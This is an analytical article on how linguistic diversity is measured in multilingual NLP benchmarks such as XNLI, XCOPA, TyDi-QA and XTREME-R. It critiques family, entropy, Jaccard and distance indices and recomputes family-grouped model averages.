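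The family index depends on sample size. A benchmark with one language per family scores 1, the maximum, whether it has one language or two hundred. Glottolog's full list of 7,674 languages, with 246 families and 183 isolates, would score 429 divided by 7,674, or 0.06. By this index, PAWS-X is about twelve times as diverse as all the world's languages. Adding a second language from each family in XCOPA would halve its score, from 1 to 0.5. The geography score would not change if each new language came from the same area as its relative, because entropy depends only on each area's share of the languages.

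The family index also doesn't reflect how evenly the languages are spread over the families. Without English, XNLI has eight Indo-European languages and one from each of six other families, which gives it a score of 0.5. Fourteen languages with two from each of seven families would get the same score, although no family would dominate. This is a serious gap because the dominance of one family is the main complaint about these benchmarks.

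The index is still useful for comparing samples with the same number of languages, because the sample with more families always scores higher. A team that can afford eleven translations and wants few of the languages to be related should therefore aim for a score close to 1. The index misleads only when the sample sizes differ, as they do in Ponti and colleagues' table.

Ruder and colleagues applied the typology and family indices to much larger samples a year later. They compared XTREME-R with its predecessor XTREME and with XGLUE, another collection of cross-lingual tests:

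| | XTREME-R | XTREME | XGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | 50 | 40 | 19 |
| Families, isolates included | 16 | 14 | 7 |
| Typology index, published | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Family index, published | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Family index, recomputed | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

XTREME-R contains all forty languages of XTREME and ten more. Two of the added languages, Haitian Creole and Cusco Quechua, belong to what Ruder and colleagues count as new families, but XTREME-R's family index is lower than XTREME's. XGLUE has half as many families as XTREME and almost the same published family index. Ruder and colleagues conclude that XTREME-R is about as diverse as XTREME while covering more languages. The typology scores support that conclusion, but the family indices are not good evidence for or against it, because a larger benchmark will usually score lower even when it covers more families.

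The published family scores for XTREME-R and XTREME are also slightly higher than the language lists imply. Ruder and colleagues name fourteen families and two isolates among XTREME-R's 50 languages, which gives 16/50, or 0.32. Their 0.34 would need seventeen families, and their 0.38 for XTREME would need fifteen, so they may have counted one too many in each. XGLUE's 0.37 is 7 families divided by 19 languages, including English. Ponti and colleagues left English out, so the scores in the two tables are not directly comparable.

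Entropy also depends on sample size, but less strongly and in the opposite direction. Suppose that half the world's languages have some feature, so that its entropy over all of them is 1 bit. Two languages drawn at random will agree half the time, which gives an average entropy of 0.5. The average rises to 0.86 for six languages and 0.95 for fourteen. Small samples therefore tend to look more uniform than the languages they come from. The benchmarks are not random samples, so this example does not show how much of the typology gap between MLQA and XNLI is due to size, but some of it may be.

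Ploeger and colleagues also object that the indices do not use the distance between pairs of languages, so they do not show how independent the languages in a sample are. In an invented example, a sample contains two languages that differ on all 103 features and an identical twin of each. Every feature splits the four languages evenly, so the typology index is 1 bit, the maximum. Four languages that all differ from one another could not score higher, although they would supply more independent evidence.

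Despite these faults, researchers still use entropy. In their framework paper, Ploeger and colleagues report the entropy of features as one of four measures and plot each against the number of languages, so readers can compare samples of equal size. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (2025) found that researchers often invoke typological diversity but still need a systematic way to measure and compare it.

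### The families of Quechua and Haitian Creole

XCOPA's perfect family score depends on its eleven languages belonging to eleven families, and two of the classifications do not match Glottolog's.

Ponti and colleagues list Quechua under Yuman–Cochimí, a family of the south-western United States and north-western Mexico. The variety in XCOPA is Eastern Apurímac Quechua, a language of Peru according to Glottolog's *Eastern Apurímac Quechua* entry. Glottolog's entry for one of its dialects, *Abancay*, places it in the Quechuan family, under Southern Quechua and then Cuscan Quechua. The error probably arose because Quechua's name resembles that of Quechan, a Yuman language in the family tree of Glottolog's *Pai* entry. Quechan is unrelated to Quechua and has about a hundred speakers or fewer in California and Arizona.

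Correcting the label changes neither the family score nor the geography score. Quechua is the only Quechuan language in XCOPA, so the number of families stays at eleven, and Ponti and colleagues had already placed it in South America. The typology index would be wrong only if they had also used the features of Quechan, and nothing in the paper suggests that they did.

Haitian Creole matters more, because Ponti and colleagues assign it to a family called "Creole", which is not a language family in the usual sense. Creole languages arose separately in many places, from contact between speakers of different languages. APiCS, an atlas of pidgin and creole languages, groups them by the language that supplied most of their vocabulary, such as English, Dutch or French.

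Glottolog and Grambank both classify Haitian as Indo-European, and Glottolog places it in the *Circum-Caribbean French* group of the Romance branch. XCOPA also includes Italian, another Romance language, so on this classification its eleven languages cover ten families and its family index falls from 1 to 0.91. TyDi-QA scores 0.90, so XCOPA's lead on this index almost disappears. The same classification reduces XTREME-R's family count from sixteen to fifteen and its recomputed score from 0.32 to 0.30.

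Ruder and colleagues also treat Creole as a family. They say this is for simplicity, and they cite a 2011 study in which Peter Bakker and colleagues argued that creoles form a distinct structural type. DeGraff, Bass and Berwick (2012) reject that argument in *Phylogenetic magic in Creolistics*. They maintain that there is no irrefutable evidence that creoles differ typologically from other languages, and that the 2011 study's methods do not reconstruct how creoles formed. Even if Bakker and colleagues are right, structural resemblance belongs in the typology index, because the family index is supposed to measure descent.

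Grouping Haitian with French is also disputable. The APiCS editors use the label "French-based" but concede that it glosses over the contribution of African languages, especially to the grammar. Grouping Haitian by that contribution instead would not bring the number of families back to eleven, because the West African languages that linguists usually credit with the most influence on Haitian, such as Fongbe, belong to Niger-Congo, which XCOPA already covers with Swahili. The number returns to eleven only if Haitian has no single parent and is counted as its own family, much like an isolate.

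Haitian is also XCOPA's only North American language. Without it, the family index under Glottolog's classification would rise from 0.91 to 1, and the geography index would fall from 1.67 to 1.36.

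## Do other measures rank the benchmarks the same way?

Other researchers' measures rank the benchmarks only partly the same way. They usually place XNLI above XQuAD, as Ponti and colleagues' typology index did. But their rankings of the larger and newer collections differ, and one measure puts XNLI at the top of the list instead of the middle.

We should expect some disagreement, because "diversity" covers several properties. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* borrows three of them from other fields. Variety is the number of categories, balance is how evenly the members fall into them, and disparity is how much the categories differ. Ten insect species have the same variety as five insect and five bird species, but less disparity. Ponti and colleagues measured variety with their family index and balance with their entropies, but none of their scores measures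 disparity directly. The survey found about 80 diversity measures used in language technology, under more than 100 names.

### Comparison with a reference sample

Samardžić and colleagues measure how closely a sample matches a reference sample that linguists designed to be diverse. The editors of WALS picked 100 languages from as many families and regions as possible. The TeDDi project later collected texts in most of them, and Samardžić and colleagues use its 89 languages, from 51 families, as their reference.

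The researchers give every language a number, such as the average length of its words, and sort the languages into bins of equal width. A benchmark usually has fewer languages than the reference, so they scale up the counts in the smaller set until both sets have the same total. If *aⱼ* and *bⱼ* are the two counts in bin *j*, the score is

*J* = Σ min(*aⱼ*, *bⱼ*) / Σ max(*aⱼ*, *bⱼ*)

This is a version of the Jaccard index, which divides the size of two sets' overlap by the size of their union. It equals 1 when the two distributions are identical and 0 when no bin contains languages from both.

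Suppose a reference has eight languages and a benchmark has four, so that each benchmark language counts twice:

| Mean word length | Reference | Benchmark | Benchmark, scaled | Smaller count | Larger count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 4 characters | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 to 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 to 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 to 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 to 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
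| **Total** | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 12 |

The score is 4/12, or 0.33. Replacing one of the three languages in the second row with one from the third row would change the totals to 6 and 10 and raise the score to 0.60.

Unlike an entropy, the bins show what the benchmark lacks, which here is every language whose words average more than five characters. But the score measures resemblance to the reference, so a variety sample that deliberately overrepresents rare types would get a lower one. The width of the bins also matters, since narrower bins pick up more differences.

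### Syntax and word length

For syntax, Samardžić and colleagues compare how often each of 103 yes-or-no features from lang2vec, the program for querying URIEL, occurs in the benchmark and in the reference. Lang2vec does not cover morphology, or word structure, so they use mean word length as a stand-in, since languages that put more grammatical information into each word tend to have longer words. The mean is 3.2 characters in Vietnamese, 4.2 in English, and 8.5 in Chukchi, a language of north-eastern Siberia. Researchers can calculate it for any language that has some text, and 500 words are enough to rank languages almost exactly as 10,000 words would.

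To test word length as a stand-in for complexity, Samardžić and colleagues built a complexity score from 26 WALS features and compared it with word length in 29 languages. The rank correlation was 0.69, which is strong but leaves about half the variation in the ranks unexplained. Turkish has the highest complexity score, 0.76, compared with 0.50 for Chukchi, although Turkish words average only 6.1 characters. Ploeger and colleagues object that average word length can vary between kinds of text in the same language. This could affect XNLI's comparison with the reference, because XNLI's telephone calls and government documents are unlike much of the reference, which includes film subtitles and Bible translations.

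Samardžić and colleagues scored only collections with at least ten languages, so they left out MLQA and PAWS-X. Their results for seven of the samples are below. The last row gives the reference's own typology index.

| Sample | Languages | Typology index (syntax) | Jaccard score (syntax) | Jaccard score (word length) | Word length, adjusted for script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TyDi-QA | 11 | 0.626 | 0.751 | 0.525 | 0.552 |
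| XTREME | 40 | 0.612 | 0.775 | 0.457 | 0.471 |
| XCOPA | 11 | 0.586 | 0.737 | 0.608 | 0.634 |
| mBERT | 97 | 0.559 | 0.710 | 0.603 | 0.617 |
| XNLI | 15 | 0.557 | 0.711 | 0.598 | 0.704 |
| XQuAD | 12 | 0.523 | 0.680 | 0.588 | 0.634 |
| XGLUE | 19 | 0.517 | 0.674 | 0.504 | 0.580 |
| TeDDi (reference) | 89 | 0.706 | | | |

The two syntax columns give nearly the same order, which Samardžić and colleagues take as validation of both measures. But both columns use the same 103 features, so their agreement shows that the choice of formula matters little without testing how well the features describe the languages.

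The fourth row refers to the languages on which Google trained mBERT, an early multilingual model. Google mostly chose the languages with the largest Wikipedias, which gave it 97 languages from 15 families. That sample is less diverse on the typology index than XCOPA's eleven languages, even though entropy tends to be higher in larger samples.

Word length ranks the benchmarks very differently from syntax. Of the nine collections that Samardžić and colleagues scored, XTREME, whose makers aimed for diversity, has the second-highest Jaccard score for syntax but the lowest for word length. The researchers fault its word-length distribution for having no languages with very long words, crowding too many languages into one bin, and differing in overall shape from the reference. Universal Dependencies, a collection of grammatically annotated texts that researchers often criticise for favouring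 European languages, has the best unadjusted word-length score, at 0.650, but only moderate syntax scores.

XNLI's rank depends on how Chinese characters are counted. The Mandarin word for "we" has two characters in Chinese script and five letters in Latin transcription. In their main results, Samardžić and colleagues counted characters in the original script, because that is what a program has to process. When they adjusted Chinese, Japanese and Korean to be comparable with alphabetic writing, XNLI's score rose from 0.598 to 0.704, the highest of all nine.

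Only one of XNLI's fifteen languages, Mandarin, needed the adjustment, but one language makes up almost 7% of the distribution. Moving that share from a crowded bin to one where the benchmark had too few languages would by itself raise the score from 0.60 to about 0.69. The rest of the increase probably comes from the same adjustment to the reference. With so few languages, the treatment of a single language can produce a difference of a tenth between two benchmarks.

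The most consistent finding is that almost every collection lacks languages whose words average more than eight characters. XCOPA and Universal Dependencies score better partly because they include some. The one in XCOPA is probably Quechua, since a related variety in the reference, Imbabura Highland Quichua, averages 8.2 characters per word. Such languages often express in one word what English expresses in several, so they are a hard test for models that split words into pieces.

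Benchmark makers could not easily fill this gap. Twelve languages in the reference average more than seven characters per word, and ten of them, including Greenlandic, Plains Cree and Chukchi, are extinct, endangered or vulnerable. The other two, Zulu and Luvale, are Bantu languages and are safe. Because the reference itself contains few languages with long words, a benchmark could match it perfectly and still include few of them.

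### Why the two typology scores differ

Samardžić and colleagues recomputed Ponti and colleagues' typology index and got higher values, such as 0.557 for XNLI where the original was 0.39. The difference looks like one of units. Multiplying the new values by 0.693, which converts bits to natural units, brings them close to the old ones:

| Sample | Samardžić and colleagues | Multiplied by 0.693 | Published earlier |
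|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA | 0.586 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| XNLI | 0.557 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| XQuAD | 0.523 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| TyDi-QA | 0.626 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| XTREME | 0.612 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| XGLUE | 0.517 | 0.36 | 0.35 |

The earlier figures for XTREME and XGLUE come from Ruder and colleagues, and the other four from Ponti and colleagues. Three values match to two decimals and two more differ by 0.01, so the earlier typology scores are very probably in natural units. This remains an inference, because nobody can confirm that Samardžić and colleagues used the same 103 features as Ponti and colleagues. Ploeger and colleagues complain in their framework paper that Ponti and colleagues did not name those features. XCOPA is the cleanest check because both teams scored the same eleven languages. The XQuAD samples may differ by as many as two languages, English and Romanian.

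If the inference is right, Ponti and colleagues made opposite mistakes in two rows of one table. They gave the typology index in natural units but its range in bits, and the geography index in bits but its range in natural units. The highest possible typology score in natural units is 0.69, so XCOPA's 0.41 would be 59% of the maximum, not 41%.

The two sets of scores agree least on TyDi-QA, which ties with XCOPA in Ponti and colleagues' scores but is clearly ahead in the recomputed ones. One possible cause is that Samardžić and colleagues counted English and Ponti and colleagues apparently did not. In a sample of eleven languages, adding or removing one could account for a difference of 0.02. XCOPA's tie for first place on typology is therefore no more secure than its lead on the family index.

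### Distance between languages and coverage of features

Ploeger and colleagues introduced two further measures in their survey of papers that claim "typological diversity". They searched about 153,000 papers, found 194 with such a phrase in the title or abstract, and judged that 110 of them made the claim about their own languages. The search missed claims made only in the body of a paper. The samples ranged from 2 to 90 languages, with a median of eleven, and tilted towards Europe. Together the papers used 315 languages, but 160 of those appeared in only one paper, while Russian appeared in 58 and Finnish in 57.

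The first measure, mean pairwise syntactic distance, addresses disparity. For a sample of *n* languages, it is the average distance over all pairs:

*D* = Σ *d*(*i*, *j*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)), summed over all *i* ≠ *j*

Ploeger and colleagues used precomputed distances from lang2vec, in which Danish is 0.22 from Norwegian, 0.59 from Spanish and 0.69 from Japanese. The average score across the papers was 0.64. The paper with the lowest score called English, French and Spanish typologically diverse, and the one with the highest used North Sámi, Galician and Kazakh.

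The second measure, feature value inclusion, uses Grambank, a database of grammatical features. For each feature, Ploeger and colleagues calculate the share of possible values that occur in the sample, then average over all features. One feature records whether a language has definite or specific articles. A sample scores 1 on that feature if it includes languages with and without them, and 0.5 if all its languages have them. The measure ignores how many languages have each value, so a sample of fifty languages scores 1 even if only one lacks articles.

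Ploeger and colleagues scored none of the four older benchmarks because their survey covered only papers that claim typological diversity. It did include XCOPA, TyDi-QA and three larger collections. MKQA consists of translated questions, and MASSIVE of commands to a voice assistant.

| Data set | Languages | Mean pairwise syntactic distance | Feature value inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| TyDi-QA | 11 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
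| XCOPA | 12, with English | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| XTREME-R | 50 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| MASSIVE | 51 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| MKQA | 25 | 0.61 | 0.89 |

The benchmarks differ little in average distance, and their inclusion mostly depends on how many languages they have. TyDi-QA and XCOPA score the same on both measures, as they did on Ponti and colleagues' typology measure. MKQA has more than twice as many languages as TyDi-QA but a lower average distance, partly because it contains clusters such as Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. Surveyed papers with more than 30 languages nearly always had an average distance between 0.6 and 0.7, and inclusion stopped rising at about 40 languages. XTREME-R covers 92% of Grambank's feature values, but Ploeger and colleagues found that it has no language classed as strongly prefixing in WALS.

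Ploeger and colleagues wanted a measure based on pairs of languages because entropy cannot detect near-duplicates. Whether an average distance can detect them depends on how one defines distance. Suppose distance is the share of features on which two languages differ. In the earlier invented sample of two opposite languages and an identical twin of each, four of the six pairs have a distance of 1 and the two pairs of twins have 0, so the average is 0.67. Four languages without twins, in which every pair differs on two thirds of the features, also have an average of 0.67. This measure would therefore miss the twins, just as entropy does.

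The result changes under Ploeger and colleagues' formula, which uses Euclidean distance, the square root of the number of differences. With distances scaled to a maximum of 1, the sample with twins still averages 0.67, but the sample without twins averages 0.82. The measure therefore reflects independence, but only because the square root gives moderately different pairs more than a proportional share of the maximum distance.

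### Is family a good proxy for structure?

Most researchers who explain why they call a sample diverse cite its language families. Typologists have a good reason to sample by family, because they study structural features and choosing languages by those features would predetermine their findings. Researchers who test models study the models' performance, so they can measure structure directly. The question is how much they lose by using family instead.

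Ploeger and colleagues argue in the framework paper that family labels lose a lot of information about grammar. Among 2,467 language varieties in Grambank, 32.42% had their closest grammatical match in a different family. In most of the 25 largest families, two members shared on average less than 60% of their feature values. The survey also suggests that choosing unrelated languages is easy but does not guarantee different grammars. The average genetic distance within the samples, which reflects family trees, was 0.94, close to the maximum, and varied little between papers. The average syntactic distance was only 0.64 and varied more.

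The figure of 32.42% also means that the closest match was a relative in about two thirds of cases. If closest matches fell at random among the world's languages, only about one in ten would be a relative, given the sizes of the largest families. Language family therefore carries a good deal of information. Some of the exceptions are unavoidable, because an isolate such as Basque has no relative to match.

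The 60% figure is harder to interpret because, in the same paper, random samples of twenty languages share 66% of their values on average. Together, the two figures would imply that related languages are less alike than randomly chosen ones. Missing data is a more likely explanation, since Ploeger and colleagues removed poorly described languages before calculating the 66% figure and may not have done so for the 60% figure.

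They also tested family as a sampling method. With twenty languages drawn from Grambank, sampling by family gave an average feature entropy of 0.69, compared with 0.68 for random samples and 0.65 for the languages most common in the surveyed papers. Methods that chose languages by structural distance reached 0.82 and 0.86. The gain from sampling by family is small partly because a random draw from a database with 215 families seldom includes many related languages. Sampling by family would make more difference in a benchmark such as XNLI, where nine of fifteen languages belong to one family. Counting families can reveal that kind of crowding, but it gives little information about how much the remaining languages differ.

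### Gaps in the databases

Apart from word length, every structural score depends on databases with large gaps. Toossi, Huai and colleagues (2024), in *A Reproducibility Study on Quantifying Language Similarity*, found that URIEL has no typological information for 1,251 of its 4,005 languages, or 31%, and no syntactic information for 43%. It nevertheless supplies a distance for every pair. Its documentation does not explain clearly how, so the team tried various formulas until they could reproduce the published numbers. One combination matched 93% of the syntactic distances to two decimal places. It represents each language as a list of ones and zeros and converts the angle between two lists into a distance:

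*d* = (2/π) arccos(*s*)

Here *s* is the cosine of the angle, so two identical lists have a distance of 0 and two lists with no ones in common have a distance of 1. Unknown features count as 0, but if nothing is known about a language, every feature counts as 1.

Two languages can share four features while the database records only the first two for one language and only the last two for the other. Their lists are then 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 1, and the distance between them is 1, the maximum. If the database had no information on either language, both lists would be 1, 1, 1, 1 and the distance would be 0. Missing data can therefore make languages with the same features look as different as possible, and make any two undescribed languages look identical.

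Both errors occur in real language pairs. *URIEL+* (Khan, Shipton and colleagues, 2024) reports that URIEL puts Croatian and Serbian, which are nearly the same language, 0.71 apart in syntax, while English and French are 0.46 apart. It also reports a distance of 0.00 between Cuna and Boruca, two indigenous languages of Central America, and of exactly 0.80 between each of them and Quiche, a Mayan language, as one would expect if URIEL had no data on Cuna or Boruca.

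The typology index and the pairwise distance treat missing language features in opposite ways. Samardžić and colleagues used the values that lang2vec fills in from similar languages, which tend to make a sample look more uniform. Ploeger and colleagues used ready-made distances that count unknown features as zeros, which often makes a sample look more varied. They removed languages with less than 5% of their features known, but a language with only six known features out of 103 would still be kept. Five of the data sets in their survey score above 0.70, and four of those contain at least one language below the threshold. Those data sets may contain genuinely unusual languages, or the languages left after the removal may also have so few known features that the distances come out too large.

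The older benchmarks mostly contain well-described languages, so these errors probably affect them less. Arabic may be an exception. According to Khan and colleagues, URIEL+ added syntactic data for Arabic that the original database lacked. The typology scores for XNLI, XQuAD, MLQA and TyDi-QA, which all include Arabic, may therefore rely partly on values borrowed from other languages.

URIEL+ expands URIEL with data from five sources, including Grambank. It raises the number of languages with syntactic data from 2,269 to 3,730 and adds 133 morphological features, which Samardžić and colleagues did not have. It gives no distance between two languages that have no known features in common, unless the user first fills in the missing values. The distance between Croatian and Serbian is now 0.00. But 87% of all values are still missing, partly because each new source adds features that it records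 for only some of the languages.

To test ways of filling the gaps, Khan and colleagues hid 20% of the known values and predicted them. The best method was right 89% of the time, compared with 80% for using each feature's average. The real gaps are probably harder to fill, because they are concentrated in languages about which little else is known.

The team also compared both databases with a distance measure that two linguists had designed for languages of Central and South America. Over 20 pairs, the rank correlation was −0.05 for URIEL and 0.19 for URIEL+, and the difference was not statistically significant. Both values indicate almost no agreement, but 20 pairs are too few for a firm conclusion.

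Later work questions both the data and the distance formula. *Less is More* (2025) still had to fill large parts of the URIEL+ table with estimates. *Modality Matching Matters* (2025) criticizes URIEL+ for using the same kind of list and the same angular distance for location, ancestry and grammar, which have different structures, and proposes a separate distance for each.

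## How much do reported averages change when the skew is corrected?

Giving every language family the same weight lowers the average scores of mBERT and XLM-R, two standard models around 2020, by 1.6 to 5.0 points on XNLI, XQuAD and MLQA. Other corrections change the averages by more, by less or not at all, and a few raise them.

The plain average adds up the scores of all the languages and divides by the number of languages. A grouped average first takes the mean within each group of languages, then the mean of those means. For *n* languages with scores *xᵢ*, and *k* groups with means *m₁* to *mₖ*:

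plain average = (*x₁* + *x₂* + … + *xₙ*) / *n*

grouped average = (*m₁* + *m₂* + … + *mₖ*) / *k*

With *k* groups, each language in a group of *s* has a weight of 1/(*k* × *s*) in the grouped average, so nine related languages together count as much as one language without relatives.

Grouping languages, like drawing a probability sample, is justified because related or neighbouring languages are not independent evidence. *Computational Typology* (2025) explains this issue, which linguists call Galton's problem. If a model does well in German because it learned a great deal from English, its Dutch score adds little new evidence.

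### The XNLI averages, step by step

Ruder and colleagues published the XNLI accuracy of several models in each of the fifteen languages. They averaged the scores only in the plain way, but the grouped averages follow from the same numbers. These are the scores of XLM-R after training on the task in English:

| Family | Accuracy by language (%) | Family mean |
|---|---|---|
| Indo-European | English 88.7, Spanish 83.7, Bulgarian 83.0, German 82.5, French 82.2, Greek 80.8, Russian 79.1, Hindi 75.6, Urdu 71.7 | 80.81 |
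| Austroasiatic | Vietnamese 79.3 | 79.30 |
| Sino-Tibetan | Mandarin 78.2 | 78.20 |
| Turkic | Turkish 78.0 | 78.00 |
| Kra-Dai | Thai 77.4 | 77.40 |
| Afro-Asiatic | Arabic 77.2 | 77.20 |
| Niger-Congo | Swahili 71.2 | 71.20 |

The plain average of XLM-R's fifteen scores is 79.24, and the average of the seven family means is 77.44, which is 1.80 points lower. This difference equals the drop in Indo-European's share of the average, from 9/15 to 1/7, multiplied by the 3.93 points by which XLM-R scores higher on the Indo-European languages than on the other six. Reducing the Indo-European share to 6.2%, the family's share of the world's languages, would lower the plain average by 2.1 points. Even removing Indo-European would lower it by only 2.4.

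The average by macro-area is 75.51. The fourteen Eurasian languages have a mean of 79.81, and Swahili, the only African language, scores 71.2. If Arabic counts as African, as in Dryer's division, the two means are 80.02 and 74.20, and the average is 77.11. Reclassifying one language therefore changes the result by 1.6 points, nearly as much as the whole correction by family.

The same calculations for mBERT and for mT5, a later model with 13 billion parameters, give:

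| XNLI average | mBERT | XLM-R | mT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66.5 | 79.2 | 84.8 |
| By family, with Indo-European split into five branches | 65.2 | 78.7 | 84.4 |
| By family | 62.9 | 77.4 | 83.3 |
| By macro-area, Arabic in Africa | 62.8 | 77.1 | 83.9 |
| By macro-area, Arabic in Eurasia | 58.5 | 75.5 | 82.9 |

The models rank in the same order in every row. mBERT, the weakest model, loses the most because its scores differ more between languages. The second row treats Germanic, Romance, Slavic, Greek and Indo-Aryan as separate groups, which gives Indo-European five of the eleven groups and removes about two thirds of the family correction.

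Part of the correction comes from including English, which is the training language and so doesn't measure transfer. Each model scores highest in English, and leaving it out reduces the amount by which the family average falls below the plain average from 1.8 to 1.3 points for XLM-R and from 3.6 to 2.7 points for mBERT. This also matters when comparing published figures, because Ruder and colleagues give mBERT's average as 66.5 in their main results but 65.4, which excludes English, beside the per-language scores.

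The training method matters more. Ruder and colleagues also trained mBERT on task examples machine-translated from English into each test language. Its Swahili score rose from 49.3 to 69.4, its plain average rose to 74.6, and the family correction shrank from 3.6 points to 1.2. The languages and test items were the same in both cases, so the error in an XNLI average depends partly on how the model was trained.

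### When grouping changes the winner

A two-point correction matters little to someone who only wants to know roughly how good a model is, but it matters more when two systems have similar scores. Anastasopoulos (2019), in *A note on evaluating multilingual benchmarks*, showed how easily the order of two parsers (programs that work out the grammatical relations between the words of a sentence) can flip. The test sets were five collections of Czech sentences, two of Polish and one of North Sámi, a Uralic language of northern Scandinavia.

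| Average over | UDify | UDPipe |
|---|---|---|
| Eight test sets | 88.4 | 87.6 |
| Three languages | 83.4 | 85.1 |
| Two families (Slavic, Uralic) | 79.3 | 82.5 |

UDify scores higher in Czech, which supplies five of the eight test sets. UDPipe scores higher in North Sámi, with 74.5 to UDify's 67.1, and the weight of that result in the average rises from an eighth to a third to a half. Anastasopoulos calls the scenario artificial and exaggerated, and one of the Czech figures is an estimate.

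Anastasopoulos then recalculated the rankings of real competitions. In a 2018 parsing contest, the winning system's score fell from 75.84 in the plain average to 67.58 in the average by family. It still won, but a different system took third place. In a 2019 contest on analysing word forms, the first two systems changed places. They had been only 0.04 points apart, and the new winner had used outside data, so the two were not strictly comparable. Scores could fall by eight points, but rankings changed mostly where systems were nearly tied.

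Family averages can also show where a method works. Anastasopoulos's own team won a 2019 contest on producing inflected word forms. Its system scored 72 in Slavic languages, compared with 47 for a strong baseline, but 32 in Uralic languages, where the baseline scored 61.

An invented example in *Average Is Not Enough* (Pikuliak and Šimko, 2022) has the same structure as the parser example. Method A scores 76, 79 and 74 in Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese and 52 in Persian. Method B scores 63, 62 and 59 in the first three and 74 in Persian. A has the higher plain average, 70.25 to 64.5. Averaging the three Iberian languages first, then averaging the result with Persian, puts B ahead, 67.7 to 64.2. But all four languages are Indo-European, so averaging by family would not change A's lead. Pikuliak and Šimko object to family averages partly because someone has to decide whether to group by Indo-European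 as a whole or by its branches, and either choice can hide differences within a group.

Pikuliak and Šimko also examined an earlier study that compared methods for recognising names in text across 41 languages, more than half of them Germanic, Italic or Slavic. Method A, which learned from other languages, averaged 64.5, and method B, which learned only from a small amount of data in the test language, averaged 62.1. When Pikuliak and Šimko mapped the languages by structural features, they saw that A's advantage lay almost entirely in one cluster of European languages. B was better in nearly all the others, and also in Greek, Russian, Ukrainian, Bulgarian and Macedonian, which do not use the Latin alphabet.

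Averaging the scores in Pikuliak and Šimko's table over the seven language families in the sample, which they did not do, gives about 55 for A and 60 for B. A lead of 2.4 points for A becomes a lead of nearly 5 for B. Much of B's lead comes from Tamil, the only Dravidian language, where A scored 25. Without Tamil, B still leads, but by less than a point. Pikuliak and Šimko say they picked this case because its bias was so visible, and that they do not expect most papers to show as much.

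### Regrouping by structure

Ploeger and colleagues applied the grouped average to all of XTREME-R, but grouped languages by structure instead of descent. They used the WALS chapter on prefixes and suffixes, which sorts languages into types such as "strongly suffixing", "weakly prefixing" and "little affixation", and gave each type that occurs in a test the same weight. The average fell in 21 of the 25 combinations of model and test.

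Correcting the skew lowered the average XNLI score from 79.24 to 76.54 for XLM-R, from 66.51 to 60.17 for mBERT and from 84.85 to 82.92 for mT5. Ploeger and colleagues take results like these as evidence that a skewed choice of languages can lead researchers to overestimate how well models work across languages.

Most of the drop on XNLI, however, comes from Swahili. XLM-R averages 80.06 on the twelve strongly suffixing languages and 78.35 on Vietnamese and Thai, which have little affixation. It scores 71.2 on Swahili, the only weakly prefixing language, so regrouping raises Swahili's weight in the average from a fifteenth to a third. Without Swahili, regrouping lowers XLM-R's average by 0.6 points instead of 2.7, and mBERT's by 2.1 instead of 6.3.

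Swahili's low score comes from about 5,000 test items, so chance in the choice of items could move it by only a point or so. But Swahili may not be representative of prefixing languages in general. If XNLI had a second weakly prefixing language and XLM-R scored 80 in it, the regrouped average would be 78.0, and more than half the correction would disappear. Ploeger and colleagues make a similar complaint in their framework paper about sampling by family, where a random choice within each family can produce very different samples and hence different results.

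The direction of the change also depends on which languages are alone in their group. The MLQA average rises by 0.62 points for XLM-R because Vietnamese, the only language with little affixation, gets half the weight and has a fairly high score. The TyDi-QA average rises by 1.78 points for mT5 because Swahili has the highest score, 87.2.

Ploeger and colleagues repeated the analysis with languages grouped by word order, the usual position of subject, verb and object. The table shows the change from the plain average, in points, for their two regroupings and for an average by family calculated from the scores that Ruder and colleagues published.

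| Benchmark and model | Plain average | By family | By prefixes and suffixes | By word order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, XLM-R | 79.2 | −1.80 | −2.70 | −0.67 |
| XNLI, mBERT | 66.5 | −3.60 | −6.35 | −0.72 |
| XQuAD, XLM-R | 77.2 | −3.60 | +0.04 | −0.10 |
| XQuAD, mBERT | 65.1 | −5.02 | −3.21 | −1.50 |
| MLQA, XLM-R | 72.7 | −1.60 | +0.62 | −1.88 |
| MLQA, mBERT | 61.3 | −2.21 | −0.46 | −4.16 |

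XQuAD shows the disagreement most clearly. XLM-R's average hardly changes when the languages are grouped by structure, but it falls by 3.6 points when they are grouped by family. Mandarin causes much of the difference. XLM-R scored only 55.0 in Mandarin, at least nineteen points lower than in any other language. WALS classifies Mandarin as strongly suffixing, so in the first structural grouping it is one of nine languages in its group, with a weight of an eighteenth. In the family average it is the only Sino-Tibetan language, with a weight of a sixth. Without Mandarin, grouping by family would lower the average by 2.1 points.

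Neither kind of grouping matches the distribution of the world's languages. Weighting families equally gives Kra-Dai as much influence as the far larger Niger-Congo, and weighting structural types equally gives rare types as much influence as common ones. A family average suits someone who wants each score to count as separate evidence. Grouping languages by their use of prefixes and suffixes suits someone who suspects that prefixes make a language harder for models, and in that case the mean for each group is more informative than the average across groups.

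### Newer models

Some recent papers report family averages, but for other tasks. *ChiKhaPo* (2025), a test of word knowledge, gives them for six models. Indo-European languages tend to score higher, but the choice of model makes a bigger difference. One model's Turkic average was 11.7% higher than another's Indo-European average. *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data* (2026) sorts about 200 languages into 22 families and compares translation-grading programs by their mean scores for pairs of families. The best programs gave their highest scores to translations into Indo-European languages.

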